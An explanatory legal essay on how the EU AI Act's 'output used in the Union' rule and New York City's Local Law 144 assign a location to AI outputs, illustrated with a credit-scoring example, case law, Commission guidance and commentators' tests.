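# Deciding where an AI output is used when jurisdiction depends on it

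## Why the law asks where an AI output is used

Some laws on artificial intelligence can bind a foreign company because people use its system's output in the lawmaker's territory, even if the company has never supplied the system there. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which covers foreign companies that put a system on the EU market and also those whose system's output "is used in the Union". Anyone who applies such a law has to assign a location to output that is intangible, can be in several places at once and often passes between people who never meet. Legislators and courts have faced the same difficulty with personal data, digital taxes, securities trades and patents, and they have not settled on one answer.

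Suppose a company in Lagos has built a model that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank in Paris sends the company the details of a woman in Lyon who has applied for one. The model computes a low score, the company sends it back, and the bank turns her down. She never sees the score and may never hear of the company. This example builds on one in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026). *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* studies what the Act means for organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It also gives similar examples, such as a fraud alert from Nairobi that an EU operations centre reviews, or a ranking of job applicants that a firm in Johannesburg produces for an EU employer.

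At least six places have some claim to be the place of use, and a small change of facts can move any of them.

| What could count | Where it is in the example | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| The server that computes the score | Lagos | The company rents computers in Frankfurt |
| The provider, who built and supplies the system | Lagos | The company relocates to Delaware |
| The deployer, who runs the system | Lagos or Paris | The two businesses change who operates the model |
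| Delivery of the score | Paris | The bank receives its files at a data centre in Dublin |
| The decision on the loan | Paris | A credit committee in London has the last word |
| The affected person | Lyon | She moves to Montréal before the bank answers |

On the original facts, Paris and Lyon are both in France, so choosing between them doesn't affect whether EU law applies. If the bank were in London, or the woman in Montréal, the choice between the two places could determine whether it applies.

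### The output and the people around it

An output is anything an AI system produces, such as a prediction, score, ranking, recommendation, decision, text or image. It does not have to leave the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on systems that companies run only for themselves, finds nothing in the Act's wording that excludes outputs seen only by a company's own staff.

A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Both definitions follow the European Commission's *Article 3*, its online text of the Act's definitions, but leave out the references to the EU market. The Lagos company is the provider. If bank staff log in and run the model on their applicants, the bank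 is the deployer. If the company runs the model and sends back only a number, the company looks like both provider and deployer, and the bank is a customer that receives the output but does not use the system.

The woman in Lyon is the affected person, meaning the person an output is about or whose position it changes. *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, notes that affected persons are not among the Act's "actors", a group that includes providers and deployers.

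The score may itself be a decision, separate from the bank's refusal. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case with very similar facts, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that a credit score is a "decision" under EU data protection law where the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The dispute did not require anyone to establish where the decision took place, but if the same reasoning applies to the Lagos score, part of the deciding happened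 in Lagos.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

A connecting factor is the fact that ties a situation to a country's law. Examples include residence, a company's nationality and the place of a sale. Lawmakers and judges choose which factor to use, and their choices differ. In the United States, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, the main federal rule against securities fraud depends on where the purchase or sale took place, while California's statute depends on where the fraudulent conduct occurred. One of these laws can therefore cover a scheme that the other does not.

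"Jurisdiction" also covers three separate powers in the standard division set out by the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's power to make its law apply to people, conduct or interests. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its power to bring people or things before its courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its power to compel compliance and punish noncompliance.

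In the example, the EU prescribes when it writes credit-scoring rules that bind the Lagos company. It has written some, but they are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses whose duties the EU has postponed, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. A French court would adjudicate if it heard the woman's claim against the company, and a French regulator would enforce if it collected a fine.

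These powers differ in reach. International law lets a state make rules for conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" with what it regulates. The Transnational Litigation Blog lists six traditional grounds: territory, effects, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, the state's own security and, for a few offences such as piracy and genocide, universal concern. But a state can generally enforce its rules only within its own territory. A French official who wants to seize a bank account in Lagos needs the Nigerian authorities to do it. The EU may therefore have a good claim to regulate the score but little means of making the company comply, while its rules can easily be enforced against the bank in Paris.

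### Why goods seldom raise the problem

A physical product such as a kettle is in one place at a time, and it normally enters the EU once, through a port where customs officers can stop it. Product law developed around that route, which RTR describes as running from manufacturer to importer to distributor to customer. The importer is by definition in the EU, so inspectors have someone there they can reach. Online selling already weakens this arrangement, because a software maker abroad can offer a download directly to customers without an importer or distributor.

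Jurisdiction over goods is harder to decide when they are sold inside other goods. The CJEU's *Case C-413/14 P* (2017) concerned agreements that the chip maker Intel had made with Lenovo, a Chinese computer company, for processors delivered in China. Intel argued that it had sold Lenovo nothing in Europe and that any effect in Europe was too remote for the European Commission to punish. The court sided with the Commission on jurisdiction because Intel's dealings with Lenovo were part of a wider strategy to keep notebooks with a rival's chips off the market, in Europe and elsewhere. The court reasoned that judging each agreement separately would split one course of conduct into pieces that might each escape EU law.

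An AI output is like a component that is easy to copy. The Paris bank can forward the score to an insurer in Milan, or show it on a dashboard that a parent company's staff open in New York. An office assistant program can include it in a one-line summary that no longer mentions Lagos. Another model can use it to calculate a credit limit or an insurance premium. Okoro and Radeljić found little official guidance on such cases, and listed incidental access, secondary use, group-wide dashboards and outputs that pass through human reviewers as open questions.

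An output can also return to the company that produced it. If the bank reports its refusals to the Lagos company, and the company trains its model on them, the woman's rejection may help set the next applicant's score. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, includes a provision on correcting bias that specifically covers feedback loops like this, "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

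Some systems, unlike the Lagos score, have a starting point that is hard to identify. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) describes AI-driven financial surveillance that gathers and analyses data across several jurisdictions. Its ability to cast suspicion on someone depends on data, computing power and networks, and no longer on presence in any one territory.

### Accessibility, targeting and effects

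Courts had to place intangible things long before they met AI systems, and three ideas from those cases recur.

Accessibility is the loosest link to a country, since it requires only that people there can reach the material, but it has sometimes been enough for jurisdiction. Husovec (2015), in *CJEU: Mere Accessibility of Websites Enough for Jurisdiction*, reports the case of a photographer, Ms Hejduk, whose pictures of buildings appeared on a ".de" website without her permission. The CJEU held that a member state's courts could hear a copyright claim simply because people there could open the site.

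Targeting means directing an activity at people in a country. In *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof*, decided in 2010, the CJEU had to say when a trader "directs" its business to a consumer's home country. One of the consumers, Mr Heller, lived in Germany and had booked an Austrian hotel online. A website reaches every country at no extra cost, the court reasoned, whether or not its owner wants foreign customers, so reach alone does not reveal an intention. There must be evidence from before the contract that the trader was minded to deal with consumers in that country. Naming the country as a market is such evidence, and so is paying a search engine to bring in its residents. Weaker signs can add up:

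- a telephone number with an international code
- a foreign or neutral domain name
- a language or currency other than those of the trader's own country
- reviews from customers abroad

An email or street address does not help, since local customers need those too.

Under the effects approach, jurisdiction depends on where conduct has its effects. In the Intel case, the CJEU accepted that the EU may apply its competition law to conduct abroad when that conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. An effect only has to be probable to count as foreseeable.

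None of this applies automatically to an AI statute. The cases about the photographs and the hotel concerned which court could hear a dispute, whereas Intel was contesting how far the Commission's power to apply competition law reached. The three ideas also give different answers for the Lagos score. The woman in Lyon cannot access the score, and the company aimed its service at a bank and has never sought her as a customer, but the score still affects her. Rules designed for websites tend to treat the visitor as the person who needs protection, and here she is a third party.

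### Three tests, and the price of a wrong answer

The place of use can be fixed in three main ways:

- Under the residence test, an output is used where the affected person lives or is located.
- Under the enforcement test, an output is used where an authority can make its orders effective against those responsible.
- Under the reliance test, an output is used where someone receives it and acts on it.

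If a test is too broad, several countries' duties apply to the same score. Nigeria can regulate the company because it operates there, and the EU can regulate it because of what happens in France. The Transnational Litigation Blog points out that customary international law has no rule for ranking such claims. Intel warned the CJEU of conflicts with other competition authorities and a risk of double punishment, but it lost on jurisdiction.

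The rule's breadth also makes a provider's duties hard to predict. *The EU AI Act and Private International Law*, from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL), observes that providers would have to anticipate where customers may run their systems and where the outputs may end up. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, objects that the person who uses the output triggers the rule while the provider bears most of the consequences. Bartylla would excuse a provider who had done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the EU. Okoro and Radeljić describe European clients who impose some of the burden by contract, writing AI Act demands into questionnaires, warranties and audit clauses even for suppliers who may fall outside the Act.

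A test that is too narrow leaves people without protection. If only the place of computation counted, a Paris bank could avoid European rules on scoring by buying scores computed in Lagos. The CJEU has long refused to tie competition law to the place where companies make their agreements, because that would give them "an easy means of evading" it.

The SCHUFA case exposed a less obvious gap. If the lender's refusal had been the only decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, because the agency would not have decided anything. The lender could not have given her one either, since, as the CJEU noted, a lender generally does not have the information. The problem is worse when the lender and the agency are in different countries. The woman in Lyon can sue a bank, but it may not know why the model gave her a low score, and the people who do know are in Nigeria.

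## The EU AI Act: output "used in the Union"

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists whom the Act covers, in seven points. Four of them turn on where a system, a company or a person is. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, those four cover:

- (a) providers who place an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service in the EU, wherever the providers are based
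- (b) deployers established or located in the EU
- (c) providers and deployers in a third country (any country outside the EU), "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union"
- (g) affected persons located in the EU

Points (a) and (b) work much like ordinary product law. A provider places a system on the market by making it available in the EU for the first time. It puts a system into service by supplying it to a deployer for first use there, or by starting to use it there itself. Either the system has to reach the EU or the business running it has to be there. Under point (c), both can stay outside the EU while only the output enters it. Bartylla calls this point a long-arm statute, the American term for a law that gives a state's courts jurisdiction over defendants outside the state.

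The Act does not define what it means to use an output. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* notes that the Commission has said elsewhere that "use" of a system has a broad meaning. But using a system differs from using its output. The Paris bank that receives a credit score from Lagos relies on the output without running the model.

Point (c) also covers only AI systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a component of a system, and the Act sets separate duties for providers of such models. Those duties arise under point (a), once the provider places the model on the EU market. Suppose an American company sells a chatbot only in the United States, and a consultancy in Chicago uses it to write a report for a client in Berlin. The report may bring the consultancy and the chatbot's provider under point (c), but it does not by itself trigger the model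 provider's duties.

Point (g) names no provider or deployer. Although it resembles a residence test that the woman in Lyon would meet, her presence alone probably does not bind a company in Lagos.

### "Is used" and "intended to be used"

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article's wording. *Recital 22*, published online by the European Commission, explains point (c). It gives the example of an EU business that hires a business outside the EU for an activity that a high-risk AI system will perform. The foreign business processes data lawfully collected in the EU and sends back the output, although nobody has placed the system on the EU market, put it into service there or used it there. The Paris bank and the Lagos company have almost exactly this arrangement. According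 to the recital, point (c) is meant to prevent circumvention of the Act and protect people located in the EU.

The recital limits the Act's reach over foreign companies to output that is "intended to be used in the Union", a condition missing from the article. This makes no difference for the Paris bank's score, because the Lagos company knew where the score was going. Suppose instead that the company sold the score to a bank in Accra. A year later, that bank moved the customer's file to its Paris branch, where staff used the old score to set a new credit limit. Under the article, the output is now used in the EU, but the recital gives the company a good defence because it intended the score for Ghana.

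Shortly before the Act was published in 2024, Hickman and Harper wrote in *The EU AI Act's extraterritorial scope* that the difference in language was slight but material. They argued that, on a literal reading of the Act's article, any organisation that provides or deploys AI anywhere in the world could fall under the Act because of events it does not control. They did not think the recital would settle the matter, because a court would still have to decide how much intention it required and what would count as evidence of that intention. The recital also does not specify whether the relevant intention is the provider's, the deployer's or the recipient's.

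The drafting history does not strongly support either reading. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament had put the condition of intention into the operative text. It moved to a recital during the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments settle a law's final wording, and Bartylla can give no reason for the move. Supporters of the literal reading can argue that the negotiators considered the condition and took it out of the binding rule. Opponents can reply that the negotiators kept the words in a recital when they could have deleted them.

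*Yet another European regulation with extraterritorial application?*, a commentary for Swiss financial firms on cdbf.ch, reads the Act as covering only output that is both intended for the EU and in fact used there. In its example, an American company's system analyses trends on the US stock market, and an investor in the EU subscribes online and uses the analysis to trade in Europe. The commentary treats this as an unintended "spillover effect" that should not bring in the Act. The example is not so clear, because the company could probably find out from its billing records that it has a paying subscriber in the EU. The commentary also mentions, without endorsing it, a view that intention implies a minimum threshold, so that trivial use in the EU would not count.

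### Which duties apply now

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when many of the AI Act's duties begin but left Article 2(1) as it was. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The timetable below follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026.

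| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026, and the marking duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August |
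| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, under Annex I |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, which still appear in some recent work. In October 2026, Okoro and Radeljić wrote that the high-risk requirements had applied since August and gave 2027 as the date for products. A reader in Lagos who relied on that would wrongly think the company's credit model was already subject to the high-risk duties.

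For now, point (c) matters mainly for prohibited practices and transparency. Many of the examples lawyers argue over involve credit or recruitment, where the high-risk duties will not apply for another year.

### The Commission's guidelines of July 2026

The European Commission has issued guidance on point (c) only for the transparency obligations in Article 50, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are dated 20 July, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply. The article requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content in machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning generated or altered content that could pass as authentic, and certain texts on matters of public interest. They must also inform people exposed to emotion recognition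 or biometric categorisation.

Paragraph 10 covers third-country providers who have not placed their system on the EU market or put it into service there. The Commission repeats that point (c) can bind these providers, but says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" should not alone trigger their obligations. If a customer breaks a contract that forbids use in the EU, the use is unauthorised, and because the Commission wrote "or", the provider need not also prove that it was unforeseeable. The word "alone" leaves room for an authority to combine unauthorised use with other facts, but the Commission does not say which ones. The paragraph also preserves the power of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police the Act, to treat the output itself as non-compliant. An image could therefore breach the Act's requirements even though its foreign provider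 had no duty to meet them.

Paragraph 13 has a different rule for deployers. A third-country deployer is bound if it foresees that people will receive and use the output in the EU, which the Commission explains as directing or authorising distribution there. An example is a foreign company that generates a deepfake of a celebrity for an advertisement shown in the EU. Deployers are not bound where content reaches EU audiences through channels that are "unforeseeable and outside their control". Because the two conditions are joined by "and", a deployer seems to need both to be exempt. A company that cannot control a channel but could easily have predicted it therefore falls between the two rules. An example would be a Brazilian brand whose followers regularly repost its videos in Portugal.

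The Commission counts posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as authorising its distribution in the EU. This makes the foreseeability test close to a test of mere accessibility, which was not enough to show targeting in the hotel case. A Brazilian advertiser who posts a deepfake for local customers has not targeted anyone in Lisbon, but can foresee that people there will be able to watch it, so the wording of paragraph 13 binds the advertiser. This makes some sense for deepfakes, because the duty exists to protect viewers from deception and a viewer in Lisbon can be deceived as easily as one in São Paulo. If the same test decided where any AI output is used, it would cover professional publishers almost everywhere.

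The Commission's foresight standard also appears in neither text. The article has no mental element, and the recital requires intention. The standard is easy to understand as a compromise between the two, but the Commission only cites them together in a footnote and gives no argument for choosing it.

The guidelines also narrow the group to whom the territorial question applies. The Commission interprets a deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for deciding to use it and for how it is used, including its outputs. Technical control is not necessary. A business that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. Neither is a platform or broadcaster that only passes the content on. If a non-EU agency makes a deepfake for a French retailer and a French website shows it, the agency may therefore be the only deployer, and whether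 the Article 50 duty to label the deepfake applies depends on point (c).

The Commission says in the guidelines that they do not bind courts and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines also do not cover high-risk systems. One can fairly argue that their approach should apply there too, since the words "used in the Union" are the same for every duty. But a deepfake has an audience, so it is natural to look at where people see it. A credit score usually has one professional reader and an affected person who never sees it, and asking what audience was foreseeable does little to show which person's location counts.

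The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover only whether a system is high-risk, and their general part does not address where an output is used. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was due by the end of 2026. The Commission also promises further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, which would be a more natural place to address the question.

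One passage in the draft may still matter by analogy. Under it, a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing and examples promote those uses. An authority could take the same view of a clause saying "not for use in the EU" when the provider's website quotes prices in euros and features a customer in Munich.

### Bartylla's three steps

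Bartylla has tried to work out what point (c) means for every kind of system, starting from a distinction between outsourcing and offshoring. In outsourcing, someone hires a foreign business to run a system and send back the result, as the Paris bank did. Bartylla considers the output used in the EU if the foreign business would have placed the system on the EU market by supplying the system itself to the recipient.

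In offshoring, the business that wants the output runs the system itself, outside the EU. It might be a company that screens applicants for an EU job at its headquarters abroad, or a foreign dating app that matches its EU users with a prohibited form of biometric categorisation. The intuitive answer is that an output is used in the EU whenever it creates a risk for someone there. Bartylla thinks this is wrong in most cases and proposes three steps, to be taken in order:

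1. **Physical effect.** If a system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. A system that regulates temperatures in a server farm outside the EU falls outside point (c), even if people in the EU depend on the servers.
2. **Existing EU law.** If another EU law already governs the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that law covers the activity. Banking law governs credit, anti-discrimination law governs hiring, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data.
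3. **Affected person.** In the remaining cases, the output is used where the affected person is located. Bartylla puts systems used in arbitration here, along with those subject to the transparency duties, and accepts that the result is very broad.

Most disputes will end at the step concerning existing EU law, so Bartylla gives that step the most support. Bartylla first argues that existing laws contain compromises that the AI Act should not upset. The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that envisages offering services to people in the EU, and EU banking law excludes relationships that the customer alone initiated (reverse solicitation). If the AI Act applied whenever an AI system's output affected an EU resident, a foreign bank could be subject to the AI Act but not to EU banking law for the same loan.

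Bartylla's next argument comes from the history of point (g). Parliament introduced that point in its Amendment 149 and limited it to people affected by systems placed on the market or put into service in the EU. An affected person's location was therefore not meant to be a separate ground for applying the Act. The final text omits the limitation, but Bartylla sees no sign that the policy changed. He also notes that points (a) and (c) expressly mention third-country providers, while point (g) does not. Reading "used in the Union" as "affecting someone in the Union" would make the affected person's location a ground under point (c), although Parliament had kept it out of point (g). This argument is weaker than the first because it relies on limiting words that the legislators removed, and one could as easily infer that they wanted the limit gone.

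The remaining reason is predictability. The same phrase has to cover credit scores, dating apps and exam results, and businesses can plan more easily if its meaning follows laws they already know. This helps a multinational bank with a compliance department, but a small supplier in Lagos would have to learn the territorial scope of banking, employment and data protection law before it could tell whether the AI Act applied. Okoro and Radeljić point out that firms of that size often lack the specialist legal staff that existing guidance assumes.

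Bartylla's approach gives a clear answer to the loan example if the bank is in Paris. Supplying the model to the bank would place it on the EU market, so the score is used in the EU whether the applicant lives in Lyon or Montréal. If the bank is in London and the applicant is in Lyon, the outsourcing hypothetical produces no link to the EU. The three steps were written for businesses that run their own systems, but if they apply here too, the answer depends on how the applicant came to the bank. If the bank advertises loans in France, EU law plausibly covers its lending there, and the AI Act then applies too. If she approached the bank herself, the exception for reverse solicitation suggests that EU law does not cover the loan, and she loses the AI Act's protection as well. That result fits poorly with recital 22, which aims in part to protect people located in the EU.

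Another objection is that the legislators had the GDPR's wording available and did not use it. Hickman and Harper stress that the GDPR's rule is much narrower than point (c). Bartylla can answer that a vague phrase has to get its meaning from somewhere, but tying point (c) to the GDPR in every case that involves personal data leaves it little independent effect. Several laws also often govern one activity. Screening job applicants, for example, involves both employment law and data protection law, and Bartylla's blog post contains no rule for choosing between those laws if only one of them applies to the employer.

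Bartylla gives intention a limited role. A provider usually has no view about where its customers' outputs end up, so the relevant intention has to be that of the deployer or the non-professional user, and it should be enough that this person knows the use is in the EU. Bartylla also excuses providers who have done everything reasonable to keep their outputs out of the EU, for instance by building warnings into the system. This excuse rests on proportionality rather than intention, because Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any restriction on rights to be proportionate. In paragraph 10, the Commission similarly excuses providers for unauthorised use, but it is more generous because they need not show that they did everything reasonable.

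### A logo that moves to France

Hickman and Harper describe a graphic design company in the UK that uses commercial image generators. A customer in Morocco hires it to make a logo, then later opens an office in France and uses the logo to market its services there. On a literal reading of point (c), the design company is a deployer, the logo is content and therefore output, and the customer uses it in the EU, so the Act applies to the company even though it did not know about the use in France. A contract forbidding use in the EU would not keep the company outside the Act, because the customer might break the contract.

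The recital would excuse the company because it intended the logo for Morocco. Paragraph 13 of the Commission's guidelines would most likely excuse it too, unless there were signs of the French expansion when the company delivered the work. If the customer had asked for a French version "for the Lyon office", the company would not be excused. The exception for "unauthorised" use in paragraph 10 would not help, because that paragraph applies to providers and the company is a deployer.

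Bartylla's steps do not fit the case well. A logo controls no physical environment, and the EU laws that might apply to it, such as those on trade marks, have little to do with the risks of AI. The remaining step depends on an affected person, and it is hard to name one. French customers see the logo, but it isn't used to decide anything about them. If knowledge is necessary, as Bartylla believes, the Act would not apply, because the company did not know about the French office.

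The argument overstates the stakes, because even if point (c) covers the design company, Article 50 doesn't require it to disclose anything about an ordinary logo, which is not a deepfake, a text on a matter of public interest or a case of emotion recognition. But if the company produced a realistic video of a well-known footballer endorsing the customer's business, the literal reading would impose a disclosure duty that the company could not have known it had, which is a good reason to prefer a reading that requires foresight.

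### EU applicants for a Swiss job

A company in Switzerland uses an AI system to analyse and filter applications for a post there, and some of the applicants live in the EU. The commentary on cdbf.ch concludes that the Act should not apply, as long as the company uses the output only at its Swiss headquarters. On this view, an output is used where the employer reads and acts on it.

Point (c) refers to where the output is used, and the ranking never leaves Switzerland. An applicant in Milan could reply that she is an affected person located in the EU and that recital 22 promises people like her effective protection. But the rejection email she receives in Milan is a consequence of using the ranking. If consequences were enough, point (c) would cover any foreign decision about an EU resident, including a Swiss university's choice of students or a Japanese landlord's choice of tenants. Bartylla's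 reading of point (g) supports the same conclusion.

Bartylla's own step gives a less clear answer than the commentary. Hiring is already subject to EU law, so the question is whether EU anti-discrimination or data protection law covers recruitment in Switzerland for a job in Switzerland. Anti-discrimination law seems unlikely to cover it. If the job could be done from home in Milan, the case for EU law would be stronger, even though the same people in Switzerland would read the same ranking. The commentary's answer would change only if somebody used the ranking in the EU, for instance if a recruiter in Munich drew up the shortlist.

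The commentary applies its approach inconsistently. It treats a chatbot on a Swiss bank's website as covered by the Act because EU residents can use it, and does not consider whether the bank wanted customers from the EU. Yet it treats the American stock analyst with a paying EU subscriber as outside the Act because the analyst did not intend the output to be used in the EU. Its marketing example is easier. A Swiss bank that sends AI-written emails to prospective customers in the EU expects them to read the emails there, so every reading of point (c) covers it.

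### A human between the output and the border

A company can arrange its business so that no AI output appears to enter the EU. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for such arrangements, borrowing the practice of attacking a system to expose its weaknesses. It calls the conduct "avoision", meaning something between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In one arrangement, which it calls a human wrapper, all the models run outside the EU and deliver their outputs to people who are also outside it. Those people make a decision, and only the decision affects users in the EU. The company can then argue that a human judgment reached the EU, rather than an AI output.

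In the loan example, an analyst in Lagos would read the model's score and write "decline" or "approve" to the bank in Paris. Yew and colleagues also describe a version without a human analyst. Several models outside the EU label a video's images, speech and sound, a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one tag, and only the tag goes to the EU, where it helps users search. They do not show that any company has done this to avoid the Act, and they say there is little documentation so far. Companies do have a financial motive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

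Recital 22 seems to counter the company's argument, since one of its stated aims is to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues acknowledge this but think the argument still has some merit, because the recital, too, concerns output that an AI system produced, and a person produced the decision.

Much should depend on what the human reviewer did. If the Lagos analyst approves each recommendation in four seconds, the analyst's "decline" is in effect the model's output. People tend to defer to automated advice, as Yew and colleagues note, so a reviewer's presence is poor evidence that the model had little influence. The SCHUFA judgment is a useful comparison because the lender there also made the final decision. The same reasoning would let a court treat the analyst's verdict as a way of passing on the model's score.

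Counting any influence as use would be the opposite error. A Nigerian economist who asked a chatbot to check a paragraph would make the chatbot's provider answerable in the EU whenever a European bank read the finished report. Some threshold of influence is therefore necessary, but neither the article nor the recital sets one. Bartylla's step based on existing EU law partly avoids the problem because it depends on the location of the activity, such as lending to people in France. That location is the same whether or not someone reviewed the score first. Applying the Act still requires showing that the bank was using an AI system's output at all.

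Yew and colleagues also suggest that deployers might move servers or computation out of the EU. On its own this would achieve little, because point (b) depends on where the deployer is established or located. A bank in Paris that runs a model on computers in Singapore is still a deployer in the EU.

### Research results shared with staff in the EU

The May 2026 version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* argues that point (c) could apply in a case with no customer. In its example, an AI company outside the EU builds a highly capable system and uses it only internally, to speed up or automate AI research. The company runs the system abroad and shares the results with employees in the EU, who use them in their work.

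Which point applies depends largely on how employees in the EU get the output. If they log in and run the system themselves, the company may be putting it into service for its own use in the EU (point (a)) and may be a deployer there through its staff (point (b)). Point (c) is needed only when the system stays abroad and the employees receive finished output, such as a research memo or code. At a company with a shared document store, the applicable point can depend on whether a researcher in Dublin types the question or asks a colleague in San Francisco to do it.

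Two exclusions may still take the case outside the Act. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", if they were developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The paper concludes that the Act can apply to internal use unless the system meets the "sole purpose" condition, and that work done before the internal launch is probably exempt. A system built only to run experiments might meet that condition, but a general coding assistant that also drafts contracts for the legal department would have trouble doing so. It is unclear whether commercial research counts as "scientific", and Yew and colleagues warn that companies could label ordinary product work as research to use the exemption.

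Bartylla's steps were not designed for material like a research memo, which has no physical effect and no obvious affected person. Existing EU law may also barely address a new training method. That leaves the ordinary meaning of "used in the Union", under which an employee in Dublin who builds on a result is using it in the EU. The company sent the memo itself, so it can hardly deny that it intended this use.

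Even so, point (c) would bring in only systems, and the Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, including duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, apply to the models themselves. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and then markets that system or puts it into service, should count as having placed the model on the market. The paper argues from this that internal models can fall under the Act. But the argument is strongest where the company puts the system into service in the EU. If the system stays in California and only its findings reach Dublin, the duties on the model would need some other basis in point (a).

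## New York City's hiring law and other AI laws that name a place

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers and employment agencies, under Local Law 144, from using an automated employment decision tool "in the city" unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. They must also notify certain applicants and employees. The phrase "in the city" is much like the AI Act's "used in the Union", and the city agency that enforces the law has published a definition of it.

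The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to assess people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three ways an employer can meet that condition under the city's rules: relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. The AI Act sets no such threshold for when an output counts as "used in the Union".

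A bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The employer must publish a summary, but a low ratio does not require it to stop using the tool. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of frequently asked questions (FAQ), the data can come from several employers that use the same tool, and an auditor who limits the data to one region should explain why. The law's connection to the city therefore determines whether an employer needs an audit, but the audit may provide little information about applicants in New York.

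The department also says that a tool's vendor is not responsible for the audit. If the company in Lagos sold a hiring tool to a Manhattan bank, only the bank would have duties under Local Law 144. The city therefore avoids most of the difficulty of regulating a distant provider.

### What "in the city" means

Under the FAQ, an employer or agency uses a tool in the city if at least one of these is true:

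- The employee will work at a New York City office, even if only for part of the week.
- The employee will work entirely remotely, but the job is associated with a city office.
- An employment agency uses the tool, and the agency is in the city.

For employers, the department looks at the location of the job, while for employment agencies, the agency's own location in the city is enough. A Manhattan bank whose own recruiters screen applicants for its Boston branch is therefore not covered, but a Manhattan agency that does the same work for the bank is. This isn't the most obvious reading of the statute. The notice provision, quoted in Seyfarth's *New York City Holds Roundtable on the use of Automated Employment Decision* (2023), begins "In the city, any employer or employment agency that uses" such a tool, which could easily refer to the place where recruiters read the scores.

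Whether the law applies depends on the location of the job or agency, but the notice requirement also depends on where the candidate lives. Employers and agencies have to notify only candidates "who reside in the city".

### Four applicants

Suppose a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, applies for a job at a Manhattan office. The employer needs a bias audit because the job is in the city, but it doesn't have to notify her, because she lives outside the city. She may well see a notice anyway, since the department lets employers put it in a job posting or on the employment page of their website.

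A man in Brooklyn who applies to a Boston employer for a job in Boston gets neither the audit nor the notice. According to Seyfarth, city officials gave almost the same example at a roundtable in May 2023, that of a Brooklyn resident applying for a job in Jersey City. The Swiss commentary discussed above reached a similar result for EU applicants to a Swiss job, but it relied on where the employer used the ranking rather than where the job was, as New York does. However, if a Manhattan employment agency screened the Brooklyn man for the Boston job, the agency would need an audit and would have to notify him.

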